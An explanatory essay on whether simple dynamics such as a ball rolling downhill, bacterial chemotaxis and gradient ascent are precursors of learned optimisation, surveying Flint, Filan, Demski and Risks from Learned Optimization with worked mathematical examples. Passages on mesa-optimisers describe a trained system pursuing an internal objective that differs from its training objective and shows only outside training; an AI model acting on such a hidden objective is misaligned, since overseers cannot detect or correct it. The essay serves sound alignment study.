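# Whether simple optimisation-seeking dynamics are precursors of learned optimisation

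## The question and the background it needs

Optimisation-seeking dynamics move a system toward a maximum or a minimum without the system representing that end point as a goal. A trained AI system may perform learned optimisation, which means that it internally compares possibilities as it runs and chooses one that scores well on an objective. Whether the first is a precursor of the second is an open question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the ends their makers intend. The question is difficult partly because "precursor" can mean several things.

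A ball placed on the side of a valley rolls to the bottom, even if it is nudged on the way down. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint counts the ball and the valley together as an "optimising system", because the pair tends toward a small set of end states from a much larger set of starting states, despite disturbances. The ball contains no representation of the bottom of the valley and is moved only by gravity and the slope under it at each moment.

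The bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves toward sugar by alternating between runs and tumbles. During a run, its flagella turn together as a bundle and push it roughly straight ahead. During a tumble, the bundle comes apart and the cell turns to a new heading. A mean run lasts about one second and a mean tumble about a tenth of a second, according to the review *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* explains that the cell senses changes in concentration over time as it swims, and that its runs tend to last longer while the attractant is rising. The cell does not compare the concentration at its front with the concentration at its back. Because runs up the gradient tend to last longer than runs down it, the cell moves up the gradient over many runs. This requires a short memory to compare the current concentration with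 that of a moment ago, but no map of the dish and no internal state that encodes where the sugar peaks.

The third case is a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid, and a bad push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read the network's internal state as it played and found what look like routes for the boxes, formed before the pushes happened. In one of their examples, the network starts with a short route that turns out not to work and replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers altered these internal routes, the network's play changed accordingly.

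The ball ends up low, the bacterium ends up where there is plenty of sugar, and the network ends up with the boxes on their targets, so each system scores well on some quantity. The question is whether the ball and the bacterium are early forms of what the network does or only look like it from the outside. On one view, the three form a series in which each system reaches its end despite more obstacles than the last. On another, working out a route and discarding it before moving is a different kind of process, not a more elaborate form of rolling downhill. Judging between these views requires some terms from mathematics and machine learning.

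### Objectives, gradients and hills

An objective function takes a candidate and returns a numerical score. The candidate can be a single number, a route through a maze or the values of a billion parameters. Optimising means looking for a candidate with a high score, or a low one if the score measures something unwanted, such as error. Reversing the sign of the score turns one problem into the other.

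For a function of one variable, the gradient is just the slope. For a function of many variables it is a list of slopes, one for each variable, and taken together they point in the direction of steepest ascent. Hill-climbing means improving a quantity by repeated small steps, each chosen from local information about which way is up. In its gradient form the rule is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla f(x_t),$$

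where $x_t$ is the current candidate, $\nabla f(x_t)$ is the gradient at that point and $\eta$ is a small positive number, the step size. Change the plus to a minus and the rule is gradient descent.

Flint's worked example is a short program that finds the square root of two. Its objective is $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x$ is $\sqrt{2}$, and the slope of that objective is $4x(x^2-2)$. The program starts with a guess of 1, where the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.001, the next guess is 1.004, the one after is about 1.008, and the guesses keep rising until they settle at 1.41421. Before the end, the program contains a current guess and a formula for the slope, but not the answer. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the later steps correct it and the program reaches the same result.

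Flint claims this for every starting number the computer can store, which is too strong for the program he prints. From −1 it settles on $-\sqrt{2}$. At 0 the slope is zero, so it stays there and returns 0. From any start above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the one before, and the guesses grow without limit. The set of starting states from which a process ends up in the same place is its basin of attraction, and the basin for $\sqrt{2}$ in this program leaves out all of these starting numbers.

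The two valleys in this objective, at $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$, are equally deep, but valleys or hills often differ in depth or height. Consider maximising $f(x) = -x^4 + 2x^2 + x/2$. The graph has one hill near $x = 1.06$ with a height of about 1.51, and another near $x = -0.93$ with a height of about 0.52. The first is the global maximum, the highest point anywhere. The second is a local maximum, higher than everything close to it but not the highest overall. A climber that takes small steps from $x = -0.5$ goes up the lower hill and stays there, because every direction from the top leads down. It would have to lose height to reach the higher hill, but it only takes steps that go up. A procedure that could compare the heights of a point on each hill would not have this problem, though it would need a way to generate the points.

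### Networks, and what training changes

A neural network is a function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Computing an output from an input, layer by layer, is called a forward pass.

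The difference between weights and activations is important here. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the activations depend on the input, so the same weights produce different activations for different Sokoban boards. Some networks also carry activations over from one moment to the next, which gives them a working memory. The Sokoban network does this, and it runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

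A network's weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure uses an objective called the loss to measure how badly the network does, then moves every weight a little way down the gradient of the loss. The simplest case has one weight $w$ and an output of $wx$. Suppose the input $x$ is 2, the right answer is 6 and $w$ starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to $w$ is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises $w$ to 1.8, which changes the output to 3.6 and reduces the error to 5.76. More steps bring $w$ close to 3. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once, but each step still relies on the local slope, so training is a local search through the space of possible networks.

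Unlike that example, reinforcement learning doesn't need a right answer to compare with. The system acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training adjusts the weights so that it collects more reward over time. A system can learn to play Sokoban from rewards for getting boxes onto targets, without being told the correct move at each step.

Reinforcement learning systems can be model-based or model-free. A model-based system has a model of the world, a component that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero is model-based. Before each move, it searches through the outcomes its model predicts and picks the action with the best predicted long-run consequences. A model-free system has no such component, so its network maps what it observes to an action, and training adjusts that mapping.

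The term "model-free" can be confusing, because people in the field also call any trained network a "model", so a model-free agent is a model too. The term describes what the designers put in, and leaves open whether training has produced machinery in the weights that does the job of a world model. Bush and colleagues therefore define planning by whether the agent predicts the consequences of its future actions, by whatever means, and uses those predictions to choose what to do. They don't require an explicit world model. Nobody built planning into their model-free Sokoban network, so if it plans, it learned to.

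### Two places where optimisation can happen

Training optimises a network's weights. The trained network may also perform optimisation in its activations when it runs, but whether it does is a separate question for each network.

Suppose that training rewards a network for getting through mazes. The network might learn a heuristic, a rule that maps a situation to a response without comparing the outcomes of alternatives, such as "follow the wall on the right". In that case, all the optimising happened during training, while gradient descent was searching for weights that worked. But training might instead produce weights that encode a path-finding procedure. Given a new maze, the network's activations would represent candidate paths, and the network would keep the ones that lead to the exit. This network would be optimising as it runs, even though its weights stay fixed.

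Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe two levels at which optimisation effort can be applied. The outer process can use it to find a finely tuned network, or the network can use it to find finely tuned actions. They call the outer process the base optimiser, and a trained system that itself optimises a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below" and contrasts with "meta". A system that plays noughts and crosses doesn't need to optimise, because a few simple rules give perfect play. The best chess and Go programs at the time of the paper did much of their optimisation during play, using a tree search guided by learned heuristics. Engineers had written that search by hand, however, and it is uncertain whether training can produce one that nobody wrote.

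The same paper offers an analogy from biology but warns that it will not survive close scrutiny. In the analogy, natural selection is the base optimiser. A plant carries out responses that selection settled long ago, whereas a human brain also optimises within a single lifetime and can produce behaviour that is entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers.

Simple dynamics appear both in training and in the trained network, which is one source of confusion. Gradient descent is a form of hill-climbing, so the ball in the valley is a fair picture of training, though the valley has billions of dimensions. A network in use could also behave rather like the bacterium, moving toward good outcomes through a series of local corrections without comparing alternatives. The question here is how either sort of simple dynamics relates to optimisation in the activations. We can't tell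 whether a network optimises in its activations from the fact that training optimises its weights, because gradient descent produced both the wall-following network and the path-finding network.

Watching the two networks may not settle it either, since they could take the same steps through every maze in the training set. Evan Hubinger argued in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that one cannot tell from behaviour during training whether a network pursues an internal objective or has a good stock of heuristics, although the two kinds of network may act very differently once conditions change.

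### Where the question arose

The idea is older than the 2019 paper. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*, a wiki entry on the forum where much of this discussion took place, traces a similar thought to a message Wei Dai sent to a mailing list in December 2003. It also lists "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemons" as earlier names. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace "optimization daemons", which they thought made the phenomenon sound too human. They worried that a learned optimiser's objective might differ from the one its designers trained it on, and that the difference might appear only in situations that training had not covered.

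*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The ball does not meet this definition, and neither does the bacterium on the account above. Gradient descent does meet it, because it searches over weights, which suggests that hill-climbing and search are not strict opposites.

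Others soon replied that the definition left out powerful systems that steer without searching. A guided missile, for example, reaches its target by correcting its course as it flies, without trying out other paths. Some critics doubted that even people, who were supposed to be the standard example, would qualify, since most human action involves no explicit scoring of options. If the critics are right, the difference between the bacterium and the Sokoban network may not be search, or there may be no sharp boundary between them. The 2019 paper had already granted in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, though it assumed that search provides enough structure for one.

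## Systems that move toward a maximum without representing it

Hill-climbing moves in separate steps of size $\eta$. If the steps get smaller and more frequent, they merge into a continuous motion, which mathematicians call gradient flow:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \nabla f(x).$$

At each moment the velocity of $x$ equals the gradient of $f$ at the place where $x$ is. The chain rule gives the effect on the height:

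$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x(t)) = \nabla f(x) \cdot \frac{dx}{dt} = \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length is never negative, so $f$ never falls. It stops rising only where the gradient is zero, for example at a peak or at a pass between two hills. Under the stepwise rule, $f$ can fall because a step can overshoot. Flint's square-root program diverges from starting values above about 22.4, whereas the continuous version converges to $\sqrt{2}$ from any positive starting value.

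A quantity that never falls may still not reach a maximum. If $f(x) = x$, the flow rises forever because the function has no maximum. On the two-hilled function from the previous section, a flow that starts at −0.5 ends on the lower hill, just as the small-step climber did. The flow depends only on the slope at the current point and does not compute where the maximum is.

### What a stable system descends

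A ball in a valley doesn't follow gradient flow, because it has momentum. It rolls through the bottom, climbs part of the far side and comes back, so its height goes up as well as down. Its total energy, however, never goes up. Treat the ball as a sliding mass $m$ in a shallow valley with height $h(x)$, and let friction push back with a force $cv$ when the ball moves at velocity $v$. If $g$ is the strength of gravity, Newton's law gives

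$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + mg\,h(x), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = -cv^2.$$

Friction drains energy whenever the ball is moving, until the ball comes to rest at the bottom.

Energy here is a Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function for a resting point is a quantity $V$ that is zero at that point, positive everywhere else nearby, and never increasing as the system moves. If $V$ strictly falls everywhere except at the resting point, every trajectory that starts close to the point converges to it. Under gradient flow toward an isolated peak $x^*$, the shortfall $f(x^*) - f(x)$ is a Lyapunov function.

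The motion need not follow the slope of anything. Take a point in the plane that moves according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x - y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x - y.$$

The system spirals into the origin. This can't be gradient flow for any function, because the $y$-slope of a gradient's first component must equal the $x$-slope of its second, and here those slopes are −1 and 1. Yet $x^2 + y^2$ falls throughout, at a rate of twice its current value.

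Lyapunov functions are always available for systems like these. Suppose that the motion is smooth enough, and that every start near a resting point stays near it and eventually converges to it. A converse theorem then guarantees that some function falls along the motion throughout the basin of attraction. When convergence is fast enough there is even a recipe for one. From each starting state $x$, follow the motion to its end and add up the squared distance from the resting point along the way:

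$$V(x) = \int_0^\infty \lVert x(t) - x^* \rVert^2 \, dt, \qquad x(0) = x.$$

As the system moves, less of the journey remains, so $V$ falls. For the simplest case, $dx/dt = -x$, the recipe gives $x^2/2$.

The recipe constructs the function from the system's behaviour. This can be done for every stable system, so saying that such a system minimises some function adds nothing to saying that it is stable. The function isn't unique either, since $V^3$ falls whenever $V$ does. The claim is informative when the function is chosen before the behaviour is observed. In Flint's program, $(x^2-2)^2$ was fixed before the program ran, and the program could have failed to reduce it.

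Someone could drop even the requirement of stability and call the exact outcome of any trajectory the thing that the system was "optimising" for. *Defining optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, compares this to the old point that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function. The group doesn't regard the trick as a serious threat, though it thinks a good definition has to explain what is wrong with it. The Lyapunov version is harder to dismiss because it requires many different starting points to converge on the same place, which is a real property of a system and one that most trajectories don't have.

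### Run and tumble

The bacterium's drift up a sugar gradient comes from a few chemical reactions:

1. Receptors at one end of the cell bind the attractant. Binding suppresses an enzyme called CheA.
2. When CheA is active, it attaches phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which diffuses to the motors that turn the flagella. CheY with a phosphate attached makes a motor more likely to reverse, and a reversal breaks up the bundle and starts a tumble. More attractant therefore means fewer tumbles and longer runs.
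3. Another pair of enzymes slowly adds methyl groups to the receptors or takes them off, which brings CheA back toward its usual activity. The methylation level lags behind the concentration, so it works as a rough record of the concentration a few seconds ago.
4. The tumbling rate depends on the gap between present binding and that lagging record. In still, uniform surroundings the gap closes and the cell goes back to its usual rate, whether the sugar is thin or thick.

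The fourth step makes it hard to attribute a goal to the cell. A cell with a preferred sugar concentration would behave differently at low and high concentrations, even after it had adapted to them. *E. coli* responds to changes in concentration, and no concentration triggers a signal that it has reached a target.

A toy version makes the arithmetic plain. A walker on a line takes one step per tick in whichever direction it faces. After a step uphill it reverses with probability 0.2, and after a step downhill it reverses with probability 0.5. On a long slope, its uphill runs last $1/0.2 = 5$ steps on average and its downhill runs last $1/0.5 = 2$. It therefore spends 5/7 of its time heading up and 2/7 heading down, and drifts uphill by

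$$\tfrac{5}{7} - \tfrac{2}{7} = \tfrac{3}{7}$$

of a step per move. A peak 300 steps away takes about 700 moves to reach.

The walker keeps moving when it reaches the peak. Every step off the top is downhill, so it soon turns round, overshoots the peak in the other direction and turns round again. Suppose the line has a single peak at position 0. In the long run, each step away from the peak multiplies the time the walker spends at a position by 5/8. Balancing the rates at which the walker enters and leaves each position shows that it spends 3/16 of its time exactly on the peak and about 92 per cent within five steps of it. Its average distance from the peak is 13/6 steps.

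The walker stores its heading and whether its last step went up or down. It has no variable for the peak's location or height. If the hill moves, the walker drifts to the new peak without having to update a stored location. Because its randomness sometimes takes it downhill, it can cross a shallow dip, unlike the strict climber that got stuck on the lower of two hills. Once it has set off from a peak toward a dip three steps deep, it reaches the bottom without turning back a quarter of the time. A deep dip will keep it from crossing for a very long time.

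Adapted behaviour can exist without even this much sensing. Todd, Wilson and colleagues (1994), in *The blind breeding the blind*, simulated creatures on a 64-by-64 grid that had no sensors and no internal state. At each tick a creature picked at random whether to eat, move, split in two or sit still, with probabilities that stayed fixed for life. Offspring inherited these probabilities with occasional mutations, and creatures that ran out of food energy died. Different patterns of food growth led to different behaviour, including looping movements that served to keep time. Todd and colleagues called the behaviour "adapted" rather than adaptive, since all the adjustment happened between generations. If food started growing in a new pattern, an individual creature would carry on as before, whereas the walker would respond within a few steps. Flint builds his definition on this ability to correct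 course along the way.

### Flint's optimising systems

Flint defines an optimising system as one that keeps tending toward a set of end states despite disturbances. He calls these states the target set, which must be smaller than the basin of attraction. His definition covers the whole physical system, including both what does the optimising and what is optimised, so it doesn't require a separate "optimiser". He then compares such systems on three measures.

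A system's robustness is how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb, and how large they can be, without changing where it is heading. The ball recovers from changes to its position and velocity, but not from being turned into a cube. The square-root program recovers if someone overwrites its current guess, but not if they overwrite its code. A tree is far more robust than either. Flint imagines one in a sealed space a hundred metres on each side. Someone can shift the soil, strip leaves or saw off a branch, and the tree will still grow toward its full size. It can sprout a new trunk if it is cut at the base. The exact arrangement of its branches may change, so the target has to be a set of configurations rather than a single one.

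Duality is the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic. It can still succeed if someone moves the vase, but a tiny fault in the robot may make it fail. The tree doesn't divide in this way. Natural selection produced the tree's ancestors, but it doesn't drive this tree's growth from seed to full height. DNA is a better candidate for the optimising part, but every cell has a copy, and DNA does nothing without the cell around it.

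Retargetability is how easily a microscopic change can give a system a new target without making it less robust. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells will make it put the vase somewhere else. No comparable change makes a ball roll to a different place in the valley. The tree falls in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells. The square-root program is easy to retarget. Replacing the 2 in its slope formula with a 3 makes it converge to $\sqrt{3}$.

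The walker is a less obvious case. If someone swaps its two probabilities, it drifts downhill at 3/7 of a step per move, as fast as it used to climb. But no setting of the two probabilities will make it settle ten steps to the left of the peak. So a system that represents no goal may still have an internal setting that reverses its direction, even if no setting lets us choose its destination.

Two of Flint's examples do not meet the definition. If someone nudges one billiard ball while the balls are bouncing around a table, they all come to rest in a different arrangement. If someone nudges a satellite, it enters a new orbit and stays there. A small disturbance affects the billiard balls much more than the satellite, but neither system corrects it. Later in the essay, Flint mistakenly gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that attracts the motion around it. He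 had excluded the satellite earlier because an ideal orbit doesn't attract nearby orbits.

Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to an attractor in the theory of dynamical systems. One reader argued that the clause about disturbances is therefore redundant, since a system that stays inside the basin after a nudge will converge anyway. That is true of nudges to the system's state, but the clause is not redundant when a disturbance changes something that the description had treated as fixed, such as by putting a wall across the ball's path. Flint places systems on a continuous scale according to how many disturbances of this kind they survive.

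### Bits, bottle caps and livers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a measure that looks at the outcome instead of the path. The LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization* sets it out. Rank the possible outcomes by preference, and let $p$ be the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as good as the actual one. The process then has

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

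bits of optimisation. A one-in-a-million result scores $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 19.9$ bits. The ranking has to come first. Every final arrangement of billiard balls is wildly improbable, but that earns no credit unless someone had already ranked that arrangement near the top.

The measure also depends on what counts as chance. On a line of 1,001 positions with the peak in the middle, eleven positions lie within five steps of the peak, so a random placement would do as well as the walker about once in 91 tries, which gives 6.5 bits. On a line of 1,000,001 positions, the same walker with the same two probabilities scores 16.5 bits, but it takes about 580,000 moves from an average start, compared with about 580 on the shorter line. Dovetail's *Optimization* uses "optimisation power" to mean optimisation per unit of time, whereas the wiki entry uses it for the total. By Dovetail's measure,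 the same walker is about 400 times weaker on the longer line.

A related idea is that a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower if the system were missing or did something random instead. Daniel Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, gave two counterexamples. A bottle cap keeps in water that would otherwise soon spill or evaporate, so it passes the test, although it is only a rigid object that somebody designed. Filan admitted that Yudkowsky's approach can exclude the cap, because it is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object than as an optimiser. The second counterexample, a liver, is harder to dismiss in that way because a liver is complicated. Its owner would have a much lower bank balance without it, but it is still wrong to call the liver an optimiser of bank balances.

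The test also fails in the other direction. Filan's later post *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In such a case, one robot might push a ball to the bottom of a valley while a second stands by, ready to do it if the first fails. Removing the first robot would not change the outcome, even though it pushed the ball.

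Flint rules out the bottle cap because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and because nothing brings back a molecule of water that someone moves outside. He rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimises, since a person who works to make money forms an optimising system together with the economy around them. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

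One reader replied that the first ground depends on how Flint defined the basin. If the bottle is in a sealed room and its cap lets water molecules in but not out, molecules from the room will wander in one by one until nearly all of them are inside. This bottle is an optimising system if the basin includes states with water in the room, but no more of one than the ordinary bottle if the basin includes only states in which the water is already inside. The objection is much weaker if the basin is defined as all the states that actually lead to the target, because its boundary is then not a matter of choice. Under that definition, the bottle with the one-way cap is an optimising system and the ordinary bottle is not. Flint accepted much the same result for a container engineered to evaporate water and condense it in the middle. He wrote that it too would be an optimising system and, like the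 rolling ball, would have nothing resembling agency.

Filan wanted a definition of optimisation that would not only classify systems correctly but also refer to the internal workings of the algorithm, so that people could apply it before running anything. He worried that someone might train a learned optimiser without realising it, and that a definition that requires watching the system run would identify it too late. He counts gradient ascent as optimisation because he can tell from the procedure that each iteration improves the objective a little. In a later review of the post, Filan wrote that he knew of nobody who had produced such a definition.

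### Where Flint's definition strains

A metal bar that is hot at one end will even out. Nearly any starting pattern of temperatures leads there, short of one that vaporises the bar, and if someone heats a spot halfway through, the bar evens out again. A reader offered this as a counterexample to Flint, and the mathematics makes it a strong one. For an insulated bar with temperature $T(x,t)$, heat flows according to

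$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = k\,\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2},$$

where $k$ is a constant of the metal. This is exactly gradient descent, up to a constant factor, on the total squared steepness of the temperature profile, $\int (\partial T/\partial x)^2\,dx$. The bar is also more robust than most computers. Chip a piece off and heat still spreads through the rest, whereas losing a speck of the right chip can disable a machine.

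Flint's discussion of the universe suggests a reply. The universe drifts toward maximum disorder, but he considers it at most an extremely weak optimising system, because almost all possible arrangements of its matter are already disordered, so the target fills nearly the whole basin. The same is true of the bar if one counts arrangements of its atoms, but if one counts temperature profiles, the even ones are a tiny minority and the bar is a strong optimiser. How strongly the bar optimises therefore depends on which states one counts, and the definition doesn't specify which to use.

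The choice of states also causes a more artificial problem. Suppose a hundred two-valued variables are added to a system's description, with a rule that resets them all to zero at every tick. The basin becomes $2^{100}$ times larger while the target stays the same size, so the system appears to gain a hundred bits of optimisation, although the added variables do nothing of interest. The reader who raised this suggested choosing the simplest adequate description, but two observers may disagree about which description is simplest. Flint insists on describing actual physical configurations, which helps because it rules out adding imaginary variables.

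Classical mechanics poses another problem, because the laws of motion for an isolated system preserve the volume of any set of exact states. A large set can stretch and fold, but it can't shrink into a small one. When the ball comes to rest, its energy has gone into the motion of atoms in the valley, and the number of possible detailed states hasn't dropped. The narrowing appears only if one tracks the ball's position and ignores the atoms. Another reader therefore objected that no closed physical system meets the definition. Flint had foreseen part of this and suggested either assuming an outside source of power or requiring only that the tendency last until some time $T$. *Defining optimization* similarly says that optimisation may be a temporary property of a trajectory. Neither of Flint's changes removes the need to choose which features of the system to track.

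Someone also has to choose the target. Flint's satellite doesn't return to its old orbit, but slight drag makes a satellite in low orbit tend toward wreckage on the ground from a wide range of starting orbits, so it is an optimising system if wreckage is the target. If it has thrusters that hold its altitude, it is an optimising system for the original orbit, and drag is a disturbance. A reader pointed out that the definition depends heavily on whether the target set seems to the observer like a natural class, which depends on what the observer has seen before. This concern applies to trained AI systems too, where many quantities may settle into a narrow range, such as the average size of the weights, and Flint's definition provides no way to pick out the ones that matter.

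Some goals have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will always prefer to go faster. Flint noticed the same thing about bank balances, which have no upper limit. Several readers suggested ranking states instead of dividing them into target and non-target, and Dovetail does this, defining an optimising system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. The ordering has to be chosen before watching the system, or the Lyapunov problem returns, because every stable system goes up some ordering. Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimisers, though boring ones, and is interested only in the kind it calls agents.

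Flint's definition also leaves out some procedures that clearly optimise. A program could minimise a function by differentiating it and solving for where the slope is zero. For $x^2 - 6x$ the slope is $2x - 6$, so the answer is 3. The program doesn't start with a guess and improve it. If someone changes the 6 in the slope to an 8 halfway through, the program returns 4 and nothing corrects the error. It lacks the robustness that made the square-root program an optimising system, but it still finds minima, and it would score at least as well as gradient descent on Yudkowsky's measure.

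Flint called this a fascinating case but questioned why requiring time should count against a definition. One can also reply that a running program always traces a path through the states of its computer, but that path need not survive a disturbance, which is the property Flint cares about. He classes a feed-forward network that identifies faces in a single pass as an AI system but not an optimising system. A network that compared several moves and picked the best in a single pass might fail his test for the same reason, and one would have to look inside it to see the comparison.

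## Search inside a system over a represented objective

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimiser requires the system to search internally over possibilities and score them by an objective it explicitly represents. Flint looks instead at how a system responds to disturbances.

The definition sets no minimum size for the space of possibilities, which can be as small as the four directions in which a piece may move or as large as every route across a city. The search also needs an evaluation, a step that scores possibilities and uses the scores to choose one. A device that draws up three plans and rolls a die to pick one has possibilities but no evaluation. Some internal state must also encode what makes a score good.

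A bottle cap does no search and represents no objective. Hubinger and colleagues, who borrow the example from Filan, attribute the optimisation to the cap's designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water. The cap has a purpose because somebody optimised it for one, but it doesn't optimise for anything itself. They take the same view of image classifiers in general.

So whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it physically runs, and can't be determined from its inputs and outputs alone. A learned optimiser in this sense is a whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a small agent hidden inside the network. TreeQN fits this description by design, because it has a built-in tree search that it uses to plan over its own internal representation of the environment. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training might produce a similar algorithm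 in a network where nobody had built one in.

Because *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines optimisers by their internal structure, it distinguishes two kinds of objective. A system's behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of its behaviour. Every system has one, even a bottle cap, because the observer can award 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. Such a score is uninformative, like a Lyapunov function built from a system's own trajectories. A learned optimiser also has a mesa-objective, which its algorithm uses to choose between options.

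The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective without anyone noticing. In one of the paper's examples, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red and earns a reward for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" give identical scores throughout training. They diverge only when the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

### Selection and control

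The definition excludes much more than bottle caps. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper, divides optimisation into two clusters, selection and control, and points out that the paper covers only selection. A selection process can produce any option in its space, get a score for it and then try another. Only the final output matters, so trying a bad option just wastes time. A control process acts, senses the result and acts again, and each action changes what it can do next. It follows a single path, so the alternatives to its actions remain hypothetical.

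Selection is easier to measure than control because the options and the scoring are explicit, so an observer can compare the output with an option drawn at random. For a controller, the observer has to decide what the alternatives were and what would have happened without it. Yudkowsky's measure had the same problem with the walker on lines of different lengths.

Demski's examples show that the parts of the 2019 definition need not occur together. A thermostat has a sensor, a heater, a stored target temperature and a rule for correcting the temperature. One could build a similar device with so many sensors and responses that no single part encoded the target. A plant resembles a very complex version of that device, achieving complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent stored target.

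A guided missile may go further and use a simple model of the world to track its target. Demski suspects, without being sure about real missiles, that it computes its course from explicit formulae rather than by trying out different courses. If so, it represents an objective and reasons about how to reach it, but fails the 2019 definition because it doesn't search. A chess program meets the definition because it chooses each move by examining and scoring many possible moves. It is still a controller with respect to the game, since it plays a single game in which every move counts. Demski considers putting a search inside a controller the best known way to build a very powerful controller, but thinks that systems become "agent-like" somewhere before that stage.

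Natural selection filters enormous numbers of variants, keeping the ones that reproduce, but nothing in it encodes reproductive success as a score. Read strictly, the definition therefore excludes natural selection, even though Hubinger and colleagues use it as their main analogy for a base optimiser.

Demski tried several ways to distinguish selection from control more sharply, and none of them quite worked. Perfect feedback doesn't separate the two, since neural network training relies on noisy estimates and still seems to be selection, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another proposal is that in selection, earlier choices don't affect later ones. That is also true for a gambler at a row of slot machines with fixed odds, but the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull, which makes it a control problem. The best candidate was whether only the end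 result matters or every outcome along the way does. By that standard natural selection looks like control, although Demski considers it an obvious case of selection. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and that some systems, such as a chess program, need to be analysed in both ways.

A co-author of the 2019 paper agreed with this in the comments and explained the paper's choice of selection. He argued that, given a very unfamiliar input, a selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. He had little confidence in this argument, because a controller might behave coherently across a very broad range of inputs. He also wrote that a purely behavioural definition would be better, because behaviour is what does the damage, but that he and his co-authors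 had been unable to find one.

John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* replaces the distinction with one about where the options are. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They can compare the rocks one by one on a balance, discarding any that are too heavy and keeping the best so far. Or they can weigh every rock, type the weights into a spreadsheet and run the same algorithm on the numbers. The first search runs on the world and the second on a model of it. A model takes effort to make and can contain errors, but the same spreadsheet can be reused for another reference weight, or for a different task that nobody had in mind when weighing the rocks.

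A reader of Demski's essay argued that people fall back on search when they don't yet understand how their actions affect the result, rather than falling back on control when they can't search. The reader's example was a hot tub at 60 degrees Fahrenheit that should be at 102. No sequence of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm, so there is nothing to search for. Demski replied with chess, where the rules are completely known, nothing is hidden or random, and search is at its most useful. Both are right about their own examples, because knowing how a system works gives a simple rule for choosing actions in the case of the tub but not in chess.

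### Four devices on a small grid

A five-by-five grid allows an exact comparison of these mechanisms. Each square is written as (column, row), with row 1 at the top. A device starts at (1,3) and should reach (5,3). Walls fill (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4), and the device moves one square at a time, never diagonally. The grid distance between two squares is the difference between their column numbers plus the difference between their row numbers, ignoring walls.

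The simplest device only reduces its grid distance to the goal. Its sensor lights up for any direction in which the next square is open and closer to the goal, and the device moves in such a direction if there is one. It goes from (1,3), at distance 4, to (2,3), at distance 3, and stops because the wall blocks the way ahead and every other step would raise the distance to 4. Square (2,3) is on one of the shortest routes, but the next step on that route is up to (2,2), which is further from the goal in grid distance.

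Breadth-first search instead finds a route on a map before the device moves. It marks the start with 0, the open squares next to it with 1, the unmarked open squares next to those with 2, and so on. It checks each newly marked square against the stored goal. On this grid, the goal is the last of the 22 open squares to get a number, which is 8. Following the numbers back down from 8 to 0 gives a shortest route, such as two moves up, four right and two down.

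A third device stores those eight moves as a list and carries them out. If a wall blocks a move, the device stays where it is and goes on to the next entry.

The fourth device is a better controller. It behaves like the distance-reducer until no direction brings it closer. Then it records its current distance, turns left and follows the wall, keeping it on its right, until its distance falls below the recorded value. The edge of the grid counts as a wall. From (2,3), the device goes up and over the top of the wall to (4,2), where the distance is 2, and it reaches its destination after eight moves in total. It does as well as the search without having a map or comparing routes.

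| Change to the grid | Distance-reducer | Wall-follower | Memorised list | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | stops at (2,3) | arrives in 8 moves | arrives in 8 moves | arrives in 8 moves |
| Wall at (3,2) moves to (3,1) | stops at (2,3) | arrives in 6 moves | ends at (2,3) | arrives in 6 moves |
| Extra wall at (3,1) | stops at (2,3) | arrives in 14 moves | ends at (2,3) | arrives in 8 moves |
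| Goal moves to (5,1) | arrives in 6 moves | arrives in 6 moves | ends at (5,3) | arrives in 6 moves |

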